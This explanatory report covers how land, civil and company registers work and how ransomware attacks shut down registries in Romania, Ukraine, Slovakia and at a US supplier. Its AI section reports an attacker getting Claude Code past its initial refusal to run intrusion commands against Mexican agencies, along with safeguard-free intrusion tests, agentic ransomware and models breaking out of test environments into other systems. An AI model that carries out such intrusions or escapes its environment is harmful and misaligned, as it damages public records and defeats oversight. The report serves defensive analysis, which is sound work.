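# Protecting land, civil and company registers against AI-enabled destruction and forgery

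## What public registers do and how an entry gains legal force

A public register is an official record, kept by an office called a registry, of facts that strangers need to rely on, such as who owns a house, who has been born or has died, and who may sign for a company. States set up registers so that a buyer, a bank or a court can rely on the record instead of investigating the same fact each time. Someone with a stolen password or a forged deed can abuse that reliance. The amount of harm depends on how an entry gets into the register and what legal force it then has.

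### What the registers record and who relies on them

A land register lists properties, their owners and other people's claims on them, such as a bank's mortgage or a neighbour's right of way. HM Land Registry's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026) reports more than 27 million titles in England and Wales, covering over 90% of the land, and estimates the value of all land and property there at nearly £9 trillion. Buyers check the register to see whether the seller owns the house, and lenders to see who else has a claim on it. People read the register far more often than they change it. HM Land Registry's *June 2026 Transaction Data* (2026) shows that the registry completed about 350,000 applications to update the register that month and 1.13 million for official copies.

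When a register closes, it becomes clear who else relies on it. In January 2025, ransomware (software that encrypts an organisation's data so that criminals can demand payment) shut Slovakia's land register. Kinstellar's *Ransomware attack on Slovakia’s Real Estate Register causes nationwide outage* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, reported difficulties with loans, property tax, building permits, debt enforcement, bankruptcies and inheritances. Creditors could not check what land a debtor owned or register a court order stopping the debtor from selling it.

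Civil registers record events in a person's life. Get Every One in the Picture's *Handbook on Civil Registration and Vital Statistics Systems* lists births, marriages, divorces, adoptions and deaths among these events, and electoral rolls, identification services and pension funds among the registers' users. Passport offices also rely on birth entries, and border officers rely on passports. Registering a birth establishes a legal identity (Global Health Advocacy Incubator, 2022), and registering the death retires that identity so that nobody else can use it. A missing death entry can therefore help an impostor as much as a fake birth entry.

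A company register records that a firm exists, where its official address is and who its directors are. In many countries it also holds the firm's accounts and its secured debts. A bank opening an account for the firm, or a supplier about to sign a large contract with it, checks the register to find out who can legally bind the firm.

### Recording deeds and registering titles

Ireland runs two land systems. One is deeds recording, in which a registry files copies or details of documents and leaves lawyers or courts to work out who owns the land. Tailte Éireann, the state body that runs both systems, says a search in the Registry of Deeds shows only whether documents dealing with the land exist. A lawyer has to read the documents themselves to learn their effect, and the Registry does not keep them.

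The other Irish system is title registration, in which the state's register itself shows who owns the land. The Irish Land Registry opens a page, called a folio, for each property and permanently files the original title documents. The state guarantees the title shown on the folio and must compensate anyone who suffers a loss because of the registry's mistake. A buyer can accept the folio without reading the deeds behind it.

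The registrar's work also differs. *The Deed System Revisited*, an article in the surveying magazine GIM International, calls a registrar of deeds "passive" because the registrar records any deed that meets a few formal requirements. A registrar of title has a legal duty to investigate whether the transaction conveys the right. With deeds recording, the buyer's lawyer goes back through the documents at each sale, which is slow but gives another chance to detect a forgery. With title registration, the registry examines the transfer once, and later buyers rely on the result.

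Countries also differ on whether an entry creates a right or only publicises one that already exists. In England and Wales, the entry creates the right. Under section 27 of the *Land Registration Act 2002*, a transfer of registered land does not operate at law until the registration requirements are met, so a buyer who has paid and moved in is not the legal owner until then. Section 58 treats the person registered as owner as holding the legal estate, even if they would not hold it without the registration. A forged transfer has no legal effect by itself, but once the registry has acted on it, the person named on the register is the legal owner until someone gets the entry corrected.

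In most of France, an entry in the land register publicises a deed. *Does registration create rights that prevail over any rights*, a set of answers about French law collected by the European Land Registry Association (ELRA), explains that ownership passes when buyer and seller agree, and that publication makes the deed effective against third parties. The registry office checks that the deed contains the necessary particulars and that its file already shows the seller as owner. With a narrow exception for some mortgage releases, it does not check whether the deed is valid in substance. Publishing a forged deed therefore does not transfer ownership, although it may well mislead the next buyer. The European e-Justice Portal's *Registres fonciers dans les pays de l’UE* notes that the land book in the three departments of Alsace-Moselle publishes rights, while the file used elsewhere in France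 publishes deeds.

Registration systems also differ in how far a victim can undo a registered fraud. In a pure Torrens system, a form of title registration that began in South Australia, the rule of indefeasibility protects the registered owner even if an earlier document was forged. According to the RICS Land Journal, a surveyors' periodical, the person who lost the land has limited scope to regain it under such a system.

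### One house sale from application to archive

This example follows an ordinary property sale in England, in which the buyer borrows from a bank and a conveyancer (a lawyer or licensed specialist in property transfers) handles the papers. ELRA's *Process of Registration* describes the steps as they stood in about 2013. The software has since changed, but the steps are broadly the same.

The conveyancer first orders official copies of the register and the title plan. Shortly before the sale completes, they make an official search, which shows any entries made since those copies and reserves a priority period of 30 business days. If the buyer's application to register arrives within that period, it ranks ahead of competing applications received in the meantime, unless an earlier search protects one of them. The buyer then pays, gets the keys and settles the tax.

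The registry receives the application to change the owner only at this point, often some weeks after completion, according to HM Land Registry (2021). The application goes on the day list, a log of incoming applications, and the date and time recorded there determine its place in the queue.

The registry mostly checks that someone else has verified the parties' identities. Its caseworkers do not normally meet the seller, so they look for a conveyancer's confirmation that the parties are who they claim to be, or for identity evidence sent with the application. Since August 2025 the registry has also been ready to accept qualified electronic signatures, which move the identity check to the signing stage. A provider verifies the signer before they sign, using biometric checks such as facial recognition. The signature leaves a digital record that nobody can alter without detection, and a deed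 signed this way does not need a witness.

The caseworker then examines the application, comparing the seller's name with the registered owner's, looking at the dates and signatures on the deed, and confirming that the tax certificate is there. In its *Practice guide 50*, HM Land Registry reserves the right to ask for further documents or evidence before completing an application. It typically sends around 800,000 such requests a year, most of them about errors and omissions and presumably few about fraud. It can also reject a defective application on delivery or cancel it later, as set out in its *Return and rejection of applications for registration*.

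If everything is in order, the caseworker replaces the seller's name with the buyer's, removes the old mortgage and adds the new one. This entry makes the buyer the legal owner. HM Land Registry completes nearly half of its applications within a week, but its target, which it met in 2025-26, was to have 95% of outstanding work of each major type less than nine months old. Some buyers live for months in a house still registered to the seller.

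The system then generates a confirmation and an updated copy of the register, the extract that the buyer's bank will want to see. The registry archives the deeds as scans. In 2013 it destroyed the paper originals after scanning unless the applicant had asked for them back, so for many older sales the scan may be the only version left. Under HM Land Registry's current guide to registering land for the first time, *First registrations*, staff return the originals after scanning them.

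Registering a birth follows a similar process with fewer documents. An informant, usually a parent, reports the birth, and the hospital or midwife normally notifies the authorities separately. The registrar compares the two accounts, makes the entry, issues a certificate and keeps the record permanently. The child's existence doesn't depend on the entry, but without it the child has trouble proving their identity.

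When a UK company appoints a director, it has 14 days to notify Companies House, the company registry, usually online. Since November 2025, new directors have also had to verify their identity. Companies House puts the change on the public register and keeps the notice in the company's filing history. The entry only publicises the appointment, but a bank that sees a name on the register will often treat that person as a director.

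### Four ways to harm a register

An attack can damage a record's availability, integrity or authenticity. A register is available if the people entitled to use it can reach it when they need it. It has integrity if its data are complete and nobody has changed them outside the proper procedure. An entry is authentic if it comes from the person named as its source and is based on genuine documents. The table matches the four kinds of harm to these three properties and to the steps of the house sale.

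| Harm | What happens | Property damaged | What the procedure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | Nobody can search, apply or get an extract, but the data survive | Availability | Every step stops, and users notice at once |
| Destruction | An attacker deletes entries or archived documents, or encrypts them beyond recovery | Availability, and integrity if no complete copy survives | Entries or documents are missing |
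| Silent alteration | Someone changes an entry inside the database without an application | Integrity | The entry has no matching line on the day list and no deed in the archive |
| False entry | A fraudster uses the normal channel with forged documents, impersonation or stolen credentials | Authenticity | The file looks complete, but the documents or the person behind them are not genuine |

One attack can do several of these things, and an outage may last for weeks. Romania's land-registration application went offline in mid-July 2026 and restarted in stages only from 11 August (Dumitrescu, 2026, *Romania’s land registration application e-Terra restarted after ransomware attack*).

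A silent alteration or a false entry can do more damage than an outage because people go on using the register. During the Slovak outage, Kinstellar saw little room for fraud because a buyer in Slovakia acquires ownership only on registration, and registration had stopped. A registry that stays open with a false entry keeps issuing official copies that show the wrong name. A bank may lend against the property and a buyer may pay for it, both in good faith, and each new transaction adds someone who could lose from a correction. The law can also require the true owner to prove the error. Slovak law, for example, treats the register's data as correct until somebody proves otherwise.

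Restoring a register after an attack raises the same worry. Kinstellar advised clients that, once the Slovak register was back, they should check their extracts for the owner's name, the size and type of each plot, the mortgages, any notes of court proceedings and any registered leases. It also told them to collect old contracts and title deeds in the meantime to compare with the extracts.

However, one false entry usually hurts one owner, and perhaps a lender and a buyer, while a national outage holds up every sale in the country. HM Land Registry prevented 63 fraudulent registrations in 2025-26, when it processed 4.6 million applications to change the register. That figure includes only the attempts its staff caught, so it can't be used to judge how many got through.

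### Why registers attract attackers

A public register usually has only one authoritative copy. Slovakia's land register is the only one that holds information on ownership and other rights in land there. An owner's old extract or a bank's file can help prove what the register contained but cannot replace it. Criminals who encrypt a land register put pressure on every party to a pending sale, as well as the office that runs it.

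Those parties cannot simply wait, because a sale contract often has a final date after which either side may withdraw. Kinstellar warned that the attack did not automatically extend such dates under Slovak law. Loans were also at risk where the bank had made payment conditional on a title deed or a registered mortgage. These pressures give a government reason to want the register back quickly, which is what an extortionist hopes for. An attacker who only wants disruption causes the same problems without demanding money.

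Many registers are also open to public search. The digital register for England and Wales has been fully open since 1990. A fraudster there can look for a house without a mortgage, where no bank has to consent to a sale, and learn the owner's name before forging anything. According to the European e-Justice Portal's *Land registers in EU countries*, people must show a legitimate interest to consult the German land register, and only a restricted group, including courts, notaries, banks and utility companies, may use the electronic portals. That makes it harder for a stranger to pick a target, though a login stolen from a notary or bank might get round the restriction. Open search can also help protect a register, because an owner, a neighbour or a journalist can look up an entry and notice that it is wrong.

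## How attackers have shut down or wiped registers

In July 2026 an extortionist shut down Romania's land register for four weeks and deleted about 100 of the servers behind it. An interim technical report (T66, 22 July) by the country's National Cyber Security Directorate (DNSC) traces the attack almost day by day. Attackers had already closed registers in Ukraine and Slovakia in the winter of 2024-25, and in 2022 an attack on one American records supplier had disrupted offices in many counties.

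### Four days inside the Romanian registry

The Romanian registry is the National Agency for Cadastre and Land Registration, or ANCPI. A cadastre is the official record of plots and their boundaries. The agency's staff and the country's notaries work in an application called e-Terra. Outside users pay for the agency's services through a separate site, ePay.

The attacker got in through the login system for ePay at 15:23 on Friday 10 July. Anyone on the internet could reach that system, and it had publicly known security flaws, one of them known since 2021. *Government "cosmeticizes" the IT disaster at the Cadastre* (Iorgoveanu, 2026), a newspaper article sharply critical of the government, describes the break-in in detail.

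According to a timeline by the security company Rescana (2026), the attacker moved inwards from the payment site and reached an application server on Saturday. On Sunday the attacker got into the agency's source code repository and then the monitoring systems, one of which held saved passwords.

On Monday 13 July the attacker logged in as an administrator to the console that controlled ANCPI's virtual machines. A virtual machine is a complete computer that exists only as software, and one physical server can run dozens of them. Anyone with the administrator password can start, copy or delete any of the machines from the console. According to *The ANCPI attack*, a summary of T66 by Hulea, an IT consultant, the attacker then listed all 1,083 virtual machines, ran ransomware on several of the physical servers that hosted them, and deleted roughly 100 of the machines along with backup files.

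The attacker also stole data, including source code for several applications and about two million user records. This method is called double extortion because the attacker threatens to publish the stolen data as well as keep the systems locked. DNSC also found a command for sending out a copy of a domain controller, the server that holds a network's accounts and access rights. Iorgoveanu and Hulea treat that copy as stolen, while Rescana calls it an attempt.

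ANCPI's staff noticed the attack at 05:45 on Tuesday 14 July, more than 86 hours after the break-in. ANCPI gave 13 July as the day of detection when it notified DNSC, but DNSC's reconstruction and the government's press release both give 14 July. The press release left out the break-in on 10 July, so a reader could easily have thought the whole attack took place in one day.

By then most of the agency's systems were down. Besides e-Terra and ePay, the attack hit the agency's email, the agricultural register, and the online maps that town halls use.

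### What let one break-in reach everything

The first weakness was a publicly known flaw in the login system. Once a flaw is public, attackers only need to find an organisation that has not installed the fix. Updating the system would have blocked this way in, but perhaps not others, because several of ANCPI's firewalls were so old that their makers no longer issued security updates for them.

Behind the login system, the attacker found an internal management program that accepted commands without a password. The attacker used it to take control of the ePay server and recovered administrators' passwords from there.

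ANCPI had used the same administrator passwords on several devices and services, so one stolen password gave access to several of them. The administrator accounts also had no second login check, such as a code sent to a phone, so a password alone was enough to log in. Anton Rog, who heads the Romanian Intelligence Service's cyber branch, the National Cyberint Centre, later told a parliamentary hearing that the passwords were also weak and had been in use for a long time (*Parliament/IT committee hearings*, 2026, by the national news agency Agerpres).

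The damage spread because ANCPI's network had almost no internal barriers. Network engineers normally divide a network into segments and allow traffic between them only where it is needed. A public payment server does not need access to the console that can delete every machine in the building, but at ANCPI it could contact that console directly. This was probably the most damaging of the weaknesses, because proper barriers might have confined the attacker to the payment site even after the first two failures.

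The agency was also poorly equipped to detect an attack. Its antivirus software ran on employees' computers but not on the servers that DNSC examined. Actualitatea prahoveană's *Raport DNSC după atacul cibernetic la Cadastru* reports from T66 that the firewall in front of ePay kept its connection logs for seven minutes. An investigator arriving on Tuesday morning could not use those logs to examine connections from the previous Friday.

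Some reports described a different way in. According to CMS's *Cyberattack on Romania's land registry*, a law firm's note based on media coverage, the attacker entered with valid credentials obtained beforehand. Filip (2026) found in *INVESTIGAȚIE Atacul cibernetic care a blocat o lună piața imobiliară din România* that passwords belonging to ANCPI employees, and to notaries, lawyers and engineers who used its applications, had been exposed online before July. Ten days later, Filip (2026) reported in *ANCPI invocă „riscuri suplimentare de securitate”. La ce se referă* that the agency would neither confirm nor deny this, citing additional security risks.

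DNSC's reconstruction is the more reliable account of how the attacker got in, because its investigators worked from the agency's own systems. According to DNSC, the attacker entered through a software flaw and then used administrators' passwords to carry out the rest of the attack. DNSC's director, Dan Cîmpean, said leaked credentials had played a part alongside the known flaws, so the two accounts overlap. But a list of exposed notaries' passwords does not show that this attacker used any of them. Those passwords pose a separate risk, because someone who logs in as a notary may be able to file a false entry without breaking into anything.

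Cîmpean said it "wasn't a very complex attack", according to The Record's *Romania races to restore land registry after cyberattack disrupts property market*. His deputy, Ionuț-Andrei Iacoboaei, told parliament much the same in September. Neither official mentioned AI, and nothing in the published accounts of T66 suggests that the attacker needed it.

### Was the whole register wiped?

On 20 July the security newsletter Risky Business ran the headline "Hacker wipes Romania's entire land registry database". CMS wrote that the attacker had deleted key data sets after a failed extortion attempt, and that offline backups had prevented something worse. But ANCPI, Romania's land registry agency, said on 20 July that its technical and legal databases, which hold boundaries, maps, owners and mortgages, were not compromised.

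The evidence supports ANCPI on this point. The attacker encrypted and deleted virtual machines that ran the agency's applications, but the property records were in a central database on separate equipment. DNSC found no sign that the attacker had reached that database, and the screenshots the attacker published as proof of the theft do not show access to it either. ANCPI also periodically copied the database to a second site, in Brașov. In September, the head of its IT department, Eduard Gheorghe, told parliament that there was still no indication of damage to the databases.

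The headline probably came from confusing the two systems. A registry can lose the programs that search, display and update its records without losing the records themselves, but a notary can't tell from a blank screen whether the records have survived.

DNSC found no sign of access in the available evidence, but that does not prove there was none, and short-lived logs leave less evidence to find. Anyone opening the database would have noticed a mass deletion of property records, but could have missed copying or a few altered entries. The government went further than DNSC and declared the integrity of the land records confirmed. Confirming that requires comparing the entries with a trustworthy earlier copy, and looking for traces of an intruder is not enough.

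Officials were less reliable about the users' data. In the first week Cîmpean said investigators had found no evidence of stolen personal data, though he mentioned some user credentials. T66 then described the theft of about two million records from the ePay user directory, with names, email addresses, identifiers and password hashes. A password hash is a value computed from a password, and attackers can often recover a weak password from its hash. In its press release, the government advised ePay users to change their passwords, especially if they used them elsewhere, but did not tell them plainly that someone had taken the data.

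Accounts also differ on how many servers were deleted. Rog told the September hearing that the attacker had deleted about 1,000 virtual servers, ten times DNSC's figure. DNSC's figure is safer to use because it comes from a technical examination, which separately counted 1,083 machines in total. Rog may have given the number of machines the attacker could reach instead of the number deleted. However, T66 was an interim report, and a later count may have been higher.

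### The attacker and the motive

Someone using the name ByteToBreach claimed the attack and advertised internal ANCPI databases and the source code of e-Terra on an underground forum. Romanian investigators regard ByteToBreach as an initial access broker, a criminal who breaks into poorly protected systems and makes money from the access. They suspect that ByteToBreach is based in Algeria. The Israeli security company Kela has named a man in Oran as ByteToBreach, but the Romanian authorities have not verified this.

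The money motive fits what is known, but Romania Insider's *Romania confirms ransomware attack on cadastre agency, no timeline for full recovery* (2026) noted that the government had not explained what leverage the extortionist still had if the central database was safe. One plausible explanation is that the outage alone put pressure on the government. Another is that the attacker could sell the stolen source code and user records on the forum whether or not ANCPI paid. The source code also keeps some of its value after the registry reopens, because it can help the next attacker look for flaws.

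CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, describes ByteToBreach as a cybercrime actor but lists the breach among disruptive and destructive attacks. The listing fits the result. No known tool can decrypt files locked by this ransomware, and the attacker also deleted machines, so ANCPI could not have recovered everything by buying a decryption key.

### Five years of warnings

Parliament's IT committees discussed the attack on 9 September. Rog told them that his centre had found compromises and critical vulnerabilities at ANCPI as early as 2021, and had reported them to the then prime minister, the development ministry and the agency. His service had no record of an official reply from ANCPI. *SRI spune că a anunțat criza de la Cadastru* (Novacovici, 2026) dates the warnings to the governments of Florin Cîțu and Nicolae Ciucă.

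"Compromises", unlike "vulnerabilities", implies that someone had already got into the agency's systems five years earlier. The 86 hours therefore measure only how long the July attacker went unnoticed, not how long any earlier intruder did.

Rog also said that his centre had sent 1,304 notifications since 2021, 233 of them in 2025. Those figures cover public institutions in general, so they do not show how often anyone warned ANCPI. DNSC had notified 2,400 institutions of more than 40,000 vulnerabilities. An office that receives so many warnings may well stop treating any one of them as urgent. According to Cîmpean, though, the authorities had recently told organisations to fix the flaws that the attacker used.

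Both witnesses had an interest in blaming the registry. *INVESTIGAȚIE Directoratul Național de Nesecuritate Cibernetică* (Stan, 2026) reported in November that DNSC had never inspected ANCPI or dozens of other important institutions. DNSC therefore had not checked in time for the failings it later catalogued. This doesn't make T66's technical findings less credible, but it spreads the responsibility more widely than the report alone suggests.

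ANCPI had been paying outside contractors for protection. Iorgoveanu cites press reports of two cyber-protection agreements, signed in 2019 and 2023 and together worth about 2.4 million lei, and of an e-Terra maintenance contract worth 15.77 million lei. The agency reportedly signed the latest security contract on 30 April 2026, less than three months before the attack. The government has not said which contractor, if any, had to install updates or divide up the network. Radu Mihaiu, who chairs the IT committee in the lower house, told the hearing that some components had no maintenance contract at all. He thought dozens of other Romanian institutions, perhaps hundreds, could end up in the same position.

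### The restart

ANCPI's first forecasts for restoring service were far too optimistic. On 14 July it reported a "major technical incident". The next day it acknowledged a cyberattack and called the result the largest technical outage in its history, according to Zamfir's *Atac cibernetic la Cadastru* (2026). It first announced that e-Terra would return on 19 July, according to *The cyberattack on ANCPI*, by the lawyers Ispas, Ionescu and Bănică. On 20 July it was moving its applications to the government's cloud and expected to finish on 22 July. By the end of the month the government was giving no date.

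E-Terra came back online on 11 August, 28 days after the attack came to light. Dumitrescu reported that at first only the agency's staff, its local offices and notaries could use it. A small group of known users is easier to monitor than the general public, and notaries are the users the property market depends on most.

Other services took longer. On 9 September ANCPI's deputy director-general, Mircea Popa, expected systems to be fully working by the following week. Four days later, according to Rescana, local reporting still listed five services as unavailable, including the public map portal and the register of owners.

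Moving to the government's cloud left the security question open. ANCPI had said it would keep affected systems isolated until it had dealt with every weakness investigators identified. The government later spoke of restarting e-Terra in its current version and updating it afterwards. Iorgoveanu objected that flawed code and compromised passwords remain a danger in any data centre. The criticism is reasonable, though each further week offline also hurt everyone waiting to buy or sell. A registry in that position needs to know which weaknesses it can contain for a while, for example by restricting who may log in, and which it must fix before anyone connects.

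### Ukraine, December 2024

The attack on Ukraine's registers looks more like an act of war. On 19 December 2024 Olha Stefanishyna, then the justice minister, announced that a cyberattack had forced her ministry to suspend the registers it runs. About 60 databases went out of service, including those for births and deaths, companies and property rights, whereas the attack in Romania closed one registry.

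Stefanishyna blamed Russia on the first day. Ukraine's security service suspected hackers linked to the GRU, Russian military intelligence. XakNet, a pro-Russian group, claimed the attack and said it had entered through the state enterprise that operates the registers and destroyed the data along with backup copies. Such a group has reason to exaggerate, and the ministry's recovery within weeks seems inconsistent with a total loss of the data.

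The ministry gave priority to the registers of civil status, companies and property rights, on which many other public services depend. It first expected the work to take about two weeks, but getting all the registers running again took until 20 January 2025, 32 days after the announcement.

### Slovakia, January 2025

Slovakia lost its land register in the first days of January 2025. The authorities' early statements left the cause uncertain. On 9 January, CIJ Europe's *Slovak Parliamentary Committee to address land registry issues amid cybersecurity concerns* (2025) still described "concerns over potential cyberattacks". The parliamentary committee that oversees the National Security Authority, the country's cybersecurity regulator, planned to question the heads of the authority and the land registry.

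The attack turned out to be ransomware, with a demand for payment. Services came back in stages over several weeks.

Richard Takáč, Slovakia's agriculture minister, said there were strong signs that the attack had come from Ukraine, but he produced no public evidence, and opposition politicians challenged him. His claim should be treated with caution because the two countries were in a bitter dispute over Ukraine's decision to stop the transit of Russian gas on 1 January. Even a technical trace leading to Ukraine would prove little, since criminals routinely work through rented or hijacked computers in other countries. A ransom demand suggests extortion but doesn't reveal the extortionist's nationality.

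### Cott Systems and the risk of a shared supplier

American land records look harder to shut down because thousands of separate county offices keep them, and an attacker would seem to need to break into each one separately. Most of these offices record deeds, as the Irish Registry of Deeds does.

Many counties rent their software and storage from the same few companies. Cott Systems, based in Ohio, supplied several hundred local governments with systems for land, court and other public records. In late December 2022 it detected unusual activity and disconnected its servers. Clerks in several states lost access to their records at the same time and had to process property documents, marriage licences and birth certificates by hand, in some places into January. The outage may not have affected all of Cott's customers.

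In this case, the supplier caused the outage itself as a precaution. A registry that relies on a supplier can have to close even if it has made no mistakes, and it depends on the supplier to tell it whether an intruder accessed or altered its records. The state enterprise that operates Ukraine's registers plays a similar role, but it runs 60 databases rather than serving hundreds of counties.

### The attacks compared

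| Attack | Entry route | Time undetected | Damage | Length of outage | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romania, July 2026 | Known flaw in a public login system, then reused administrator passwords | Over 86 hours | About 100 of 1,083 virtual machines deleted, others encrypted; some two million user records copied; no sign of access to the property database | 28 days for e-Terra; about two months or more for five other services | Money |
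| Ukraine, December 2024 | Unclear; XakNet claims it entered through the registers' operator | Unclear | About 60 databases out of service | 32 days until all were running | Disruption, with Russian military intelligence suspected |
| Slovakia, January 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Land register's systems locked by ransomware | Several weeks | Ransom; origin disputed |
| Cott Systems, December 2022 | Unclear | Unclear | Supplier disconnected its servers, cutting off client counties | Into January 2023 in some places | Unclear |

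## What AI changes about breaking into a registry

Investigators have reported no use of AI in the Romanian, Ukrainian or Slovak attacks. But in Mexico, an attacker used commercial AI models to break into nine public bodies in the winter of 2025-26 and copied civil and property records from several of them. In tests, newer models have completed whole attacks without human help for a few hundred dollars or less. At that price, registries that were once too small to interest a skilled criminal may be worth attacking.

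### What the Mexican attacker took

Most of what is known about the breach comes from Gambit Security, an Israeli cybersecurity startup. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) covered its first findings in February, which described about a month of activity and 150 gigabytes of stolen government data. Gambit's technical report followed in April. According to SOCRadar's summary of that report, *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), the campaign ran from late December to mid-February and hit at least nine federal, state and municipal organisations. ThaiCERT's *Hacker Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* gives an earlier count of at least ten, which may be higher because it includes a financial institution.

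The table shows the losses that matter most for public registers, with SOCRadar's figures.

| Organisation | What the attacker copied |
|---|---|
| Mexico City civil registry | About 220 million civil records, hundreds of judicial records and thousands of employees' credentials |
| State of Mexico | 3.6 million property-owner records, 15.5 million vehicle records and millions of population-register entries |
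| State of Michoacán | 2.28 million property records and about 2,000 user accounts with readable passwords |
| Federal tax authority | 195 million taxpayer records and 52 million directory entries |
| National Electoral Institute | About 13,800 voter-card records |

These figures count records rather than people. A civil registry keeps entries for people who died long ago, so its total can exceed Mexico's population of roughly 130 million. The civil registry total is uncertain. Eyal Sela, a Gambit researcher, gave Live Science a list with almost the same property figures but only "295 civil records", which is so far from 220 million that a word is probably missing.

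SOCRadar lists no deleted or altered register entries, so as far as is known the attacker only stole data. But the attacker could have done more damage. In the state of Jalisco, the attacker gained control of 37 database servers and the system that ran the government's virtual machines. In Romania, an intruder with that kind of control deleted about 100 machines. The stolen employee credentials could also be used to make false entries.

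### How one operator did the work of a team

SOCRadar describes a single operator, while Live Science mentions a small group. Either way, few people were involved, and they used two AI products for different tasks.

Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs programs, generated roughly three quarters of the commands executed on the victims' machines. The attacker typed 1,088 prompts, and the tool ran 5,317 commands in response, about five for each prompt. The tool refused at first, but its safeguards failed, and about 40 minutes later the attacker was running code on a live government server.

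An intruder in an unfamiliar network normally loses time working out what each server does and which ones to attack next. The operator wrote a program that collected technical data from 305 servers at the tax authority and sent it to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which produced 2,597 reports. According to a Gambit executive quoted in Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*, the operator learned from the reports which internal targets to attack next and which credentials to use.

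The attacker used familiar methods. The attacker had 20 exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw), all for publicly catalogued flaws. Some of the victims' systems were so old that their makers no longer supported them. The models mainly saved time, but the attacker also used them to understand unfamiliar systems, and so needed less expertise than such a campaign would once have required.

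Ordinary precautions limited what the same attacker could do at Monterrey's water utility. The attacker copied about 8,500 procurement and bidding records but could not spread through the network, because the utility had kept its systems updated and managed its passwords well.

### Forged certificates and signature keys

The attacker also built a tool for forging tax certificates. A program inside the tax authority's live systems fetched a taxpayer's current details from several government databases, and a generator put those details into a forged certificate. A clerk who compared the certificate with the official data would find that everything matched. Checking a document's contents against a government database therefore gives little protection once a forger can read the same database.

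According to Thomson Reuters, the attacker also used Claude to look for the private keys to Mexico's official electronic signature. A private key is the secret file a person uses to sign electronically. Anyone who has the file, and any password protecting it, can sign a registry application as its owner, and the signature will pass as valid. It isn't clear whether the attacker obtained usable keys.

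### What the Mexican agencies dispute

The tax authority and the electoral institute dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media. Gambit had a commercial reason to publicise a dramatic case. It was founded in 2024 and announced $61 million in funding a week before it published its first findings.

Anthropic's response supports Gambit's claim that the attacker used AI. Security Boulevard reported that the company investigated, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved. Gambit also gives counts of prompts, commands and sessions, the kind of detail found in an attacker's own working files. The amount of stolen data is harder to establish. Anthropic could see what its model had been asked to do, but only the agencies can check the claimed losses against their own systems, and two of the largest agencies deny the breach.

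### A test of automated intrusion

The Mexican operator still had to steer the models with more than a thousand prompts. In November 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, measured what newer models could do without human help. It published the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. It imitates the internal network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building and securing it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, reviewed its design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it had no weak route planted for the models to find, so they had to discover their own way through. The times and costs in the table come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in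 five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost of model use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Progress has been fast. In April, the best model the AI Security Institute had tested, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, finished an easier range in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the institute's figures. That range simulated a small, weakly defended network and did have a planted route.

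The test conditions limit how far the new result applies to a real registry. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes these conditions in detail. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff watching for an intruder, so the test did not measure whether a model can avoid detection. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold in the network would. AISI plans to test separately whether models can break in from outside.

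Some of these limits matter less for a badly defended registry. The intruder at ANCPI, the Romanian land agency, got in through a publicly known flaw and went unnoticed for more than 86 hours, over five times GPT-6.2 Astra's median time. The test left out watchful staff and a secure network perimeter, but a registry in that condition has neither.

AISI also switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public models, so an ordinary customer should not get the same results. OpenAI restricts the more permissive version to approved security users. Criminals may soon not need that version if downloadable models, whose safeguards users can remove, become as capable. In 2025, downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in AISI's cyber tests. AISI has since found a smaller gap, but cautions that downloadable models may not match the most recent jumps in capability.

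Results are more mixed in a second set of tests, in which the security company Irregular has models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the "elite" category. GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% in each of the first three categories. These models still fail against well-built software much of the time, but an attacker doesn't need to find an unknown flaw if a registry runs old, unpatched systems.

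### AI in attacks outside the laboratory

An AI-driven attack has already destroyed data. CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief (July 2026)* (2026), published on 3 August, describes an extortion operation called JADEPUFFER. The researchers who reported it say a language model drove the operation. It used agentic ransomware, meaning an AI agent carried out the steps of the attack instead of only advising a person. The attack began at an exposed server running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It then collected credentials, moved into the victim's working systems, took over databases, encrypted and deleted important data, and left a ransom demand.

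That sequence resembles the Romanian attack, but CERT-EU lists the two separately and does not mention AI in its entry on Romania. Its brief summarises public reports without endorsing them, and it does not identify JADEPUFFER's victim. The case shows that software can carry an extortion attack through to deletion, but not how often such attacks succeed.

The European Commission has also lost services to a cyberattack, and its spokesperson confirmed that the attackers used AI. Martin (2026) reported in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* that the Commission detected the first signs on 22 October. The attack reportedly disrupted its personnel systems, including payroll and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days. The Commission had taken several services offline as a precaution, and it knew of no ransom demand. Investigators reportedly identified the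 tool as Artex, a freely available AI hacking platform that, according to the FBI, both criminals and state-sponsored groups use.

During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, AI models from four companies got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems by accident. Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most of them used basic methods such as reusing exposed passwords.

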